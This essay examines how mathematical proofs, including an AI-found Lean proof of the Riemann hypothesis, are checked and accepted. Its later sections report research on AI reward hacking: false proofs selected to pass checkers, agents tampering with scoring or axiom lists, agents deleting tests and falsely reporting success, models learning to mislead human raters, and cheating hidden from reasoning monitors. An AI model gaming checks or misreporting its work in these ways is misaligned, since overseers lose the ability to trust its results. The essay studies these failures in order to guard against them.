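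Formal proofs still need expert readers. Left to Solve, a website that lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to set AI agents on them, accepts solutions that software has checked. By 1 December 2026, news reports put the number of solved problems at 2,616. Number 10's *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), a post on a blog that also promotes DeMillo and Lipton's paper, supports their argument. It reports that thousands of the accepted entries still need a human decision, and that reviewers have already classified many as answers to the wrong question. At an hour each, 2,616 such decisions would take one expert about a year and a half.

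## Time for a result to be tested and accepted

Mathematicians who read a published proof for their own purposes can find a mistake that the referee missed. Mathematicians therefore trust a theorem that colleagues have used for twenty years more than one published last week.

### How waiting lowers the chance of error

A small model shows how much those extra readings are worth. Suppose that a new proof contains a serious error with probability π, and that each careful reader finds an existing error with probability q. If the readers work independently, all n of them miss the error with probability (1−q)ⁿ. Once n readers have found nothing, the chance that the proof is wrong is

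π(1−q)ⁿ / (π(1−q)ⁿ + 1 − π)

Suppose a proof has a 10% chance of containing an error, and each reader has an 80% chance of missing an error if there is one. The probability that ten independent readers all miss an existing error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If they find nothing, the chance that the proof contains an error falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Bringing it below 0.1% takes 22 readers who find nothing.

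If the ten readers learned the subject from the same teacher and check and skip the same steps, either they all find the error or none of them does. They then count as only one reader, and the chance of an error stays near 8%. Five pairs of like-minded readers would bring it down to 3.5%. Ten independent readers who only skim, with q at 0.05, would leave it at about 6%.

The formula doesn't include a paper's age, so years help only because they bring more readers, with different training and different reasons for reading. If one careful reader takes up a paper every two months, ten readings take 20 months. Time is therefore a proxy for the number and variety of careful readings, which nobody records. A paper's publication date is easy to look up, but it is much harder to find out how many people have worked through a given section.

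People who use a theorem without reading its proof test only whether the theorem is true, so their work won't expose a broken proof of a true theorem.

### Three human proofs

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that dates from the 1630s, in Cambridge in June 1993. The editor Barry Mazur divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. By the autumn, Nick Katz had uncovered a flaw through his questions to Wiles, one he had missed when he listened to Wiles explain the proof. The proof depended on an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and Wiles had not justified that bound. He acknowledged the problem publicly that December. In September 1994 he saw how to avoid it by reviving a method he had abandoned, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995, together with a second paper written with his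 former student Richard Taylor.

One persistent reader, Katz, found the gap within a few months, and repairing it took most of the remaining time. In the model, Katz's q was low while he listened to lectures and much higher when he asked Wiles to justify each line. Even a large audience of experts can therefore do little to lower the chance of error.

Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three preprints that proved the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere. He never sent them to a journal, and they were so terse that three pairs of mathematicians spent years writing out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they worked. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian, completed long accounts in 2006. The teams found gaps and some incorrect statements, but Perelman's own methods were enough to repair them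 all. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its million-dollar prize in March 2010, and he declined it.

The explanations needed testing too. In 2015, eight years after publishing their book, Morgan and Tian corrected a section of it because the mathematician Abbas Bahri had pointed out an error.

In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years. In 2003 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal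 published the proof in 2005.

Hales did not want to leave his proof at 99% certainty. He started a project called Flyspeck to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check, and he and about 20 collaborators finished it in August 2014, 16 years after the announcement. Along the way they published corrections to the original text, none of which overturned the theorem. Ordinary refereeing would not have produced that certainty, because the referees had stopped. Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that a person still conceived the strategy of Hales's proof and could explain it to someone else.

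### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

The zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from a regular series that mathematicians already understood. For more than a century mathematicians had proved theorems that assumed this hypothesis, and computers had confirmed it for the first ten trillion zeros. That was good evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not test a proof, since none existed.

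On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 40 pages every working day, a reader would need 25 years to read them.

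The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers and developers around Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalised mathematics, had spent the day running checks. They used four tests from Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on his Xena blog eight days earlier, for judging a claim that Lean has verified a theorem.

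The formal statement has to express the claim mathematicians care about. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), was written more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. The code also has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did and that they got the same exported proof file.

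The proof must then prove that exact statement, not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement alone in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code proves. Finally, the proof must not exploit a fault in Lean. Several separately written kernels accepted the proof, working from an inert copy that no malicious code in the original files could affect.

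*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how far Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had got in checking the proof by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Check | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors; finished at 16:43 |
| List the axioms the theorem depends on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
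| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Accepted all; finished at about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof | Accepted at 21:19, after about three minutes |
| lean4lean, another separate kernel | Accepted all at about 21:55; five files needed a higher step limit |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running |

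Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland distinguished this from a rejection. He published the exported proof and instructions so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of computer memory could repeat the work without relying on him, Claude or Anthropic. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported on 21 November that his own compilation and kernel runs at the University of Waterloo had finished without errors. He had also searched all the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption.

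In the model, a kernel is a reader with q close to 1 for one kind of error, a step that does not follow. One reader with q at 0.999 would cut a 10% chance of such an error to about one in 9,000, while ten human readers with q at 0.2 would leave the chance more than 100 times higher. The comparison leaves out faults in the kernel and any mismatch between the statement and the claim, which the other tests address.

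The one-day verdict also rested on much longer preparation, and a few months earlier the certificate would have been weaker. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) describes writing the con-leche checker after people found a number of bugs that summer in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. On 30 July he asked Claude to help him build a checker that would justify each of its steps. That checker proved too slow, so he went on to con-leche, which he had only just finished when the Riemann proof appeared.

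On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also made a "readable edition" four times as long as the compact one. Rubinstein's group checked the compact version the next day, and all six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The new version rewrites Alpöge and Claude's argument, so it is not an independent proof, but it gives people something shorter to study.

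Few results attract as many volunteers as the Riemann hypothesis. When Buzzard published his tests on 12 November, nobody had yet applied them systematically to the proofs in OpenAI's release, which had been public for five weeks. The same kernels were available for both, but the Riemann hypothesis got a verdict sooner because so many people wanted to know the answer.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute waits for

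The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its board adopted in September 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of rigorous examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the Institute may consider how many independent researchers have written about the solution, how many conferences have discussed it and which awards it has received. If the Institute decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

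The two-year wait has not yet begun for Alpöge's proof because a Lean archive on a personal website is not a refereed publication. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, the Institute could not have awarded the prize before November 2028. The Institute may relax its conditions for a suitable publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, but the two-year minimum still applies.

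The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, treated formal verification and acceptance as separate achievements. The Institute accepted that Alpöge had announced a proof "found and formally verified", and it expected an arduous journey from there to "rigorous human understanding". It wrote that the principles behind its rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It acknowledged that computers and formal verification were far less developed when it devised the rules, but it still considered an unhurried evaluation valuable. However, Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the Institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the Institute has not decided about the prize.

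Gamburd observes that publication used to announce a result, identify its contributors and show that they understood it, all at once, and that nobody needed to distinguish these functions. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved another Clay problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. It had a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, but at that time nobody had said publicly that they had read the text in full. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way.

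Some critics do not think a theorem is proved until people understand why it holds. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to be something that people can share and learn from. Gamburd still calls machine proofs "proofs" but, following Henri Poincaré, says that a formal certificate establishes only that no obstacle blocks the route. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, instead gives priority to the reliability that lets science and civilisation depend on mathematics.

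The community's certificate is enough for someone who needs to know only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and two more years would add little. The certificate is much less helpful to a number theorist who wants to adapt the argument to another problem. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three companies' models, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. Its second version reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest. The prize rules reward work that other mathematicians use in their own, and the Institute has good reason to wait for that, as long as nobody mistakes the wait for doubt about the theorem.

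### Whether the wait can be shorter

Much of the traditional delay came from waiting for referees to start reading. Journals allow a referee 14 weeks, but the review takes about nine hours, less than 2% of the working time in that period. The paper waits the rest of the time while the referee teaches and does research. Machines can read a paper at once. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without a model. Human experts might have taken months to agree to read it, but Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

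Formalisation can also move the testing to before the announcement. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own papers. Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations in September because its Lean verification had not finished. If Wiles had been able to do this in 1993, he would probably have found the unjustified bound before announcing his proof, since a proof assistant rejects unjustified steps. He would still have needed time to repair it.

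Ten copies of one model may check a proof no better than one reader. In the years after publication, people with unrelated interests read it, and a company cannot easily simulate that by running a program more often. Speed helps most when a kernel checks the proof, and less when the proof exists only in ordinary language.

The time it takes to find an error also depends on how often others use the result closely. Suppose two people a year do so, each with a 0.2 probability of finding the error. On average it comes to light after 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5 years. If AI systems produced 100 equally close uses a year, it would take about 18 days. But if they wrote 100 papers a year that merely cited the result, and only two people a year still tested it, the average wait would still be 2.5 years, and by then 250 papers would rest on the error. Producing mathematics faster therefore makes the delay more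 dangerous unless testing speeds up too.

People sometimes build on a result while it is still being tested. When mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the theorems that had assumed it became unconditional, so a large body of work immediately came to depend on the proof. Lean's certificate is strong enough to justify that reliance. A manuscript in OpenAI's release relied on two unconfirmed manuscripts and had no comparable support.

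A slow verdict also loses much of its value because developers replace their models so quickly. If examining a model took two years, its developer would probably have replaced it long before readers knew how reliable it had been. Readers would learn more from errors found in the first weeks, while the model was still in use.

Software allows even less time for waiting. A bank that relies on an AI-written proof about its payment program may change the program every month, replacing each version before the bank can learn much about its proof from experience. The bank can still get some of the benefit of time, and limit its losses, by sending a small share of its payments through each new version first. This will reveal frequent errors, but it will miss one that occurs once in ten million payments.

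Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into proof assistants. But they oppose calls to do it as fast as possible, because work done poorly would probably do mathematics lasting damage. People also need time to explain a proof carefully, though they can do this even when a machine produced the proof. Human experts had unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

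Checkers could replace some of the waiting time with an explicit record of who has read a proof. Bartosz Naskręcki keeps a public dashboard for Alpöge's proof that lists who has checked what, alongside a guide to the argument. With such a list, readers don't have to infer from a paper's age how many people have examined it. To use the formula, though, they would also need to know how much those people, or the programs they ran, differed in their methods.

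## Honest mistakes and false proofs selected to pass

A reader's chance of finding an error depends partly on how the error got into the proof. Referees tend to concentrate on the steps where they expect difficulty. This suits honest mistakes, because where referees look has no influence on where the author goes wrong.

Referees still miss many errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, summarise controlled trials, mostly at medical journals, in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the flaws planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few comparable measurements for proofs. Even a reliable detection rate for proofs would apply only to the kinds of mistakes in the sample, and could greatly overstate how often referees catch wrong proofs that have already passed a similar check.

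### Ordinary error, selection and training

Suppose a checker notices 95% of wrong calculations, but only 20% of the cases where a proof applies a theorem without meeting all its conditions. Suppose also that 96% of a prover's wrong proofs contain a wrong calculation and the other 4% contain a misapplied theorem. The checker's false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a given wrong proof, is then 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 8%. This figure measures the checker's performance on ordinary errors.

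If a developer runs every proof past this checker and publishes only those it accepts, missing conditions rise from 4% of the original errors to 0.032/0.08 = 40% of the errors that get through. A referee with the same strengths and weaknesses as the checker would accept 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 35% of the published wrong proofs. Selection has more than quadrupled her failure rate from 8%, although neither the prover nor the way she reads proofs has changed.

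Training can further raise the share of false proofs that the referee accepts. If the model is rewarded when the checker approves a proof, its remaining errors will shift towards missing conditions. If all of its errors become missing conditions, the referee will accept 80% of its false proofs.

Correct proofs earn the reward too, so the effect of training depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose the checker accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem the model solves half the time, about 99% of the rewarded attempts are correct. On a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, about 91% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training therefore favours convincing errors most on problems the model rarely solves.

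A prover is adversarial if somebody has trained it or selected its output for acceptance, whether or not the output is true. The term implies no conscious intent. A developer who wants correct proofs can create an adversarial prover just by keeping whatever passes the check.

### Trying until a proof passes

A checker with false acceptance rate ε rejects a given wrong proof with probability 1−ε. It rejects all of n independent wrong proofs with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one passes is

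1−(1−ε)ⁿ

| False acceptance rate ε | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a checker misses one wrong proof in a hundred, a prover that submits 100 wrong proofs will probably get at least one accepted. To keep the probability of accepting any wrong proof below 5% over 1,000 wrong attempts, the checker could miss only about one in 20,000.

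The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. One model's attempts often resemble one another, so 100 of them may be equivalent to fewer independent ones. But if the checker explains each rejection, the probability rises faster than the formula predicts, because the next attempt can avoid whatever led to the last rejection.

Retries do most damage on problems that the prover cannot solve. Suppose the prover has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 problems on any attempt and can never solve another 50, and the checker accepts a wrong proof with probability ε = 1%. After one attempt at each problem, the checker accepts about 25 correct proofs and fewer than one wrong one, so about 3% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the prover instead retries each problem until a proof passes, up to 100 times, the checker accepts about 49 correct proofs and 32 wrong ones, and the share of wrong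 proofs rises to 39%. This happens because the prover soon finishes the solvable problems but keeps submitting false proofs for the unsolvable ones.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found a similar pattern in proofs written in Lean. They tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from 2025, on 659 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. They compared separate attempts at the whole proof with a search that used Lean's results to decide what to try next. Their ordinary check required that the code compile and contain no visible placeholder for a missing step. They then used Lean to list each accepted theorem's assumptions and found that some proofs still depended on the placeholder.

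| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems passed | Still valid after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

In the worst case, the audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs. Quadrupling the number of separate attempts produced one more valid proof and raised the number of false proofs from four to eight. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of passing falsely, there would have been about 16 false proofs. The false passes were probably concentrated on a few problems, although the counts are small and come from one run per setting.

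These figures describe one fault in one model. Vamshi and Yang applied the same audit to two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and rejected none of their proofs. The developers of all three had used Lean's verdicts as rewards in training, so training for acceptance does not always lead to false proofs. DeepSeek's report had already described the fault, and one extra Lean command exposes it.

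### What limits retries

Journals do not normally let an author submit a paper to several of them at once, so a mathematician who wanted to submit 100 false proofs of the same theorem would need about 27 years at 14 weeks per report. Editors would also start to recognise her name, and in a narrow field the second journal may well send the paper to the referee who rejected it for the first. Each rejection would hurt her reputation with people whose good opinion she needs.

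A model can make 100 attempts in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company needs to see the 99 that failed. Rejection does not embarrass it, and may make the next false attempt more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and could cheat by passing an automated check without doing the task. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

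Rejection gave little protection in Vaid's experiments, where 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new tasks, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A public record of failed proofs helps mathematicians avoid repeating mistakes, but these results suggest it could spread those mistakes among AI provers that read it. The experiments did not use research mathematics, so the size of the effect in that field is unknown.

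Even if a journal or software buyer allows each AI prover only a few submissions per claim, the developer can make any number of attempts in private. When the checker is public software or a model that anyone can run, the developer can test proofs against it as often as it likes and submit only one that passes. A cap on submissions works better if the developer has no access to the checker, as with a human referee or an AI reviewer that the journal keeps secret. Even then, the private attempts will have selected for false proofs that exploit any weakness the developer's own checker shares with the secret one.

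The checker could also become stricter as the number of attempts grows. To keep the total risk from 100 attempts the same as from one, it would have to cut its false acceptance rate, ε, to about a hundredth of its value. A referee cannot become 100 times more reliable, but a kernel's false acceptance rate may already be low enough. Setting the right ε also requires knowing how many attempts there were, so the developer would have to keep a complete log that an outsider can inspect.

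Withholding the reasons for a rejection would also slow the selection of false proofs that pass, but it would remove much of the value of refereeing, since referees usually find gaps that an honest author can fill once somebody points them out. A compromise is to let the author answer questions about one version of a proof and then have somebody who took no part in that exchange check the final version.

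### Training a verifier on false proofs

A checker can also improve by practising on false proofs that were selected to pass it. In a prover–verifier game, one model learns to write solutions and a weaker one learns to judge them. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Their prover earned a reward whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that was wrong. The tasks were small and artificial, such as deciding whether an image contains a plus sign. The prover could point to a place in the image, and the verifier learned to answer "yes" only if it found the sign there. The verifier still worked when they stopped training it and optimised the prover's messages directly to mislead it.

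Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They gave the prover two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The training went in rounds:

1. The prover writes helpful and sneaky solutions to problems with known answers.
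2. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns from both to predict which solutions are correct.
3. The prover trains against the new verifier in both roles, and the next round begins.

The verifier therefore trains on false solutions that an earlier version would have accepted. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. In a separate comparison, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to be correct as on those from a less optimised model. Training only for correctness can thus make even correct answers harder to check.

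Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained in the game solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

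The translator also plays two roles. In its faithful role it must reproduce the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. It writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier scores how convincing each one is. A version gets −2 if it breaks its role or scores below the average of the four. Each of the others earns the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If the solver's answer was wrong, the faithful translator loses that amount instead, so it gains nothing by making a wrong answer look right.

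On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The solver was right on 57.0% of the problems, the translator on 56.9%, and a model trained in the ordinary game on 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing false solutions, a sign that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that part of the loss of accuracy in the ordinary game may come from not letting the prover reason before it answered.

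They also proved that, at a stable outcome of the game, the verifier accepts every correct solution that the translator writes and rejects every wrong solution that anybody could write. The proof relies on the existence of a perfect verifier, but a small model or a tired referee may be unable to become one. Training, however, covers only the wrong solutions that the sneaky prover happened to find, and a stronger prover may find others.

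*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extended these games to exchanges in which the verifier can question the prover over several rounds, and tested them on a graph problem and on checking computer code. The training needs known answers to label each solution as right or wrong, and these exist for code and school problems but not for open problems. A developer could instead train a verifier on altered versions of known theorems, but the verifier might learn to recognise the alterations.

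### Training on human approval

Many developers train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the main model to score well with the second. The raters act as verifiers, but unlike the verifiers in the games, they get no practice against answers optimised to convince them.

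*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured the effect of training models on human approval. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers more persuasively without being told to.

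The raters were not mathematicians and had not written the tasks, and the models were small by today's standards. Experts with more time would catch more errors. But an overloaded referee also has limited time and judges many steps by whether they look plausible. The contrast with Kirchner's results suggests that the verifier's training matters. Optimising answers for a fixed checker made errors harder for people to see, while training the checker alongside the prover made correct solutions easier to judge.

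### How often models take shortcuts

Measurements of how often current models cheat come mostly from programming and computer security, where an automatic test can stand in for a proof checker. The newest comparison, published in December 2026, is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file that another team was using.

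| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Even the low rates add up over many runs. If each run independently had a 4.1% chance of cheating, 20 runs would include at least one cheat 57% of the time. At 0.8%, the probability is 15%. These are not false acceptance rates, because a cheat still has to get past the checker.

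Security tests in July gave higher rates for some older models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, for example by looking up answers or attacking unrelated systems. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the rates for four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 7.8% to 12.6%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats these results as lower bounds because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

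*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined all 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 security tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. More than a third of the passes therefore came from cheating, which the pass rate alone would not show.

Cheating seems to be rarer in everyday use than in these tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study that ran ten models with the same software on scientific tasks. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

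How often models cheat depends on both their opportunity to do so and the difficulty of the task. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played games against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option, and more as that option became impractical. If AI provers behave similarly, they will take shortcuts most often on problems they cannot solve, where retries also do the most harm.

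In mathematics, most evidence comes from individual projects. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an agent repairing a large Lean proof changed the list of permitted assumptions so that a failing check would pass. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project recorded no other case. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents translated a verified compiler into Lean. The first full audit found that 1,091 statements had become trivially true. The project had also appeared to compile only because the build had skipped all the translated files. These may have been ordinary errors rather than shortcuts, but the automatic check could not distinguish the two.

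Many wrong proofs involve no shortcut. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which a model screened 700 of Erdős's problems and flagged 212 candidate solutions. People graded 200 of these and found 63 correct. The screening had let through about two wrong solutions for every correct one, roughly what selection would produce when most of the problems are too hard for the model.

### Whether honesty training is enough

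Developers can train models to be honest, and the differences between models suggest that training matters. When Gray Swan tested models on the same scenarios, some cheated almost 80 times as often as others. AISI attributes much of the cheating to training techniques, including those meant to make models follow human intentions, and not to capability alone. In Kouremetis's study, explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating would count as failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced cheated passes, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

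Cheating also tends to leave traces in a model's reasoning. Some agents in Zhang's sessions wrote in their reasoning that they should not disable a test, and then disabled it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised concerns about a forbidden action in its reasoning before carrying it out. Anyone who can read the reasoning behind a proof as well as the proof therefore has a better chance of catching a shortcut.

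Asking the model is less reliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models afterwards about their cheating, the models' answers described it as wrong less than half the time. To improve such answers, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow each answer with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). The reports often revealed failures that the answers had concealed, and training improved the reports modestly.

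In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With strong enough training pressure, the plans disappeared from the reasoning but the model kept cheating. A low measured rate of cheating can therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that the monitor detects less of the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) builds deliberate loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one, without relying on a monitor's judgment. Such tests count only the loopholes that their designers thought of.

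Honesty training also doesn't prevent the selection of false proofs that pass the checker. Suppose a perfectly honest model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it cannot solve and fails to notice its mistake in 100 of them. If the checker's false acceptance rate is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100 wrong proofs will pass. The model's reasoning will contain no plan to deceive, and the model will truthfully report that it believes the proof. The warning sign is the 99 or so similar proofs that the checker rejected, and a referee sees those only if the developer discloses them.

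## Whether several checkers are independent

A journal that doubts its referee can ask a second one, a developer can add another AI reviewer, and anyone can run a formal proof through another kernel. The extra check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of the wrong proofs they see. If one checker's misses tell us nothing about the other's, both miss a share m², which is 1% when m is 10%. If they always miss the same proofs, the second adds nothing, and both miss the full 10%. The correlation ρ measures where a pair lies between these extremes, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

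m² + ρm(1−m)

If two checkers each miss an error with probability m = 0.1, and their misses have correlation ρ = 0.6, both miss it with probability 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The second checker catches only 36% of the errors the first missed, while an independent one would catch 90%.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second checker most when both checkers are good. If two checkers each miss one wrong proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same wrong proof about one time in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to about one in 10,000.

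Checkers can miss the same errors even if they have never met. Suppose that one error in ten is subtle, and that any checker misses 80% of the subtle errors and 2% of the rest. Each then misses 9.8% of all errors. Two checkers who work apart both miss 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.4% of errors, because an error that got past one of them is probably subtle. Five such checkers all miss 3.3%, whereas five whose misses were statistically independent would all miss about one error in 100,000. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out this effect for software in 1985. Checkers therefore need to find different things difficult, as well as work apart.

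### Twenty-seven versions of one program

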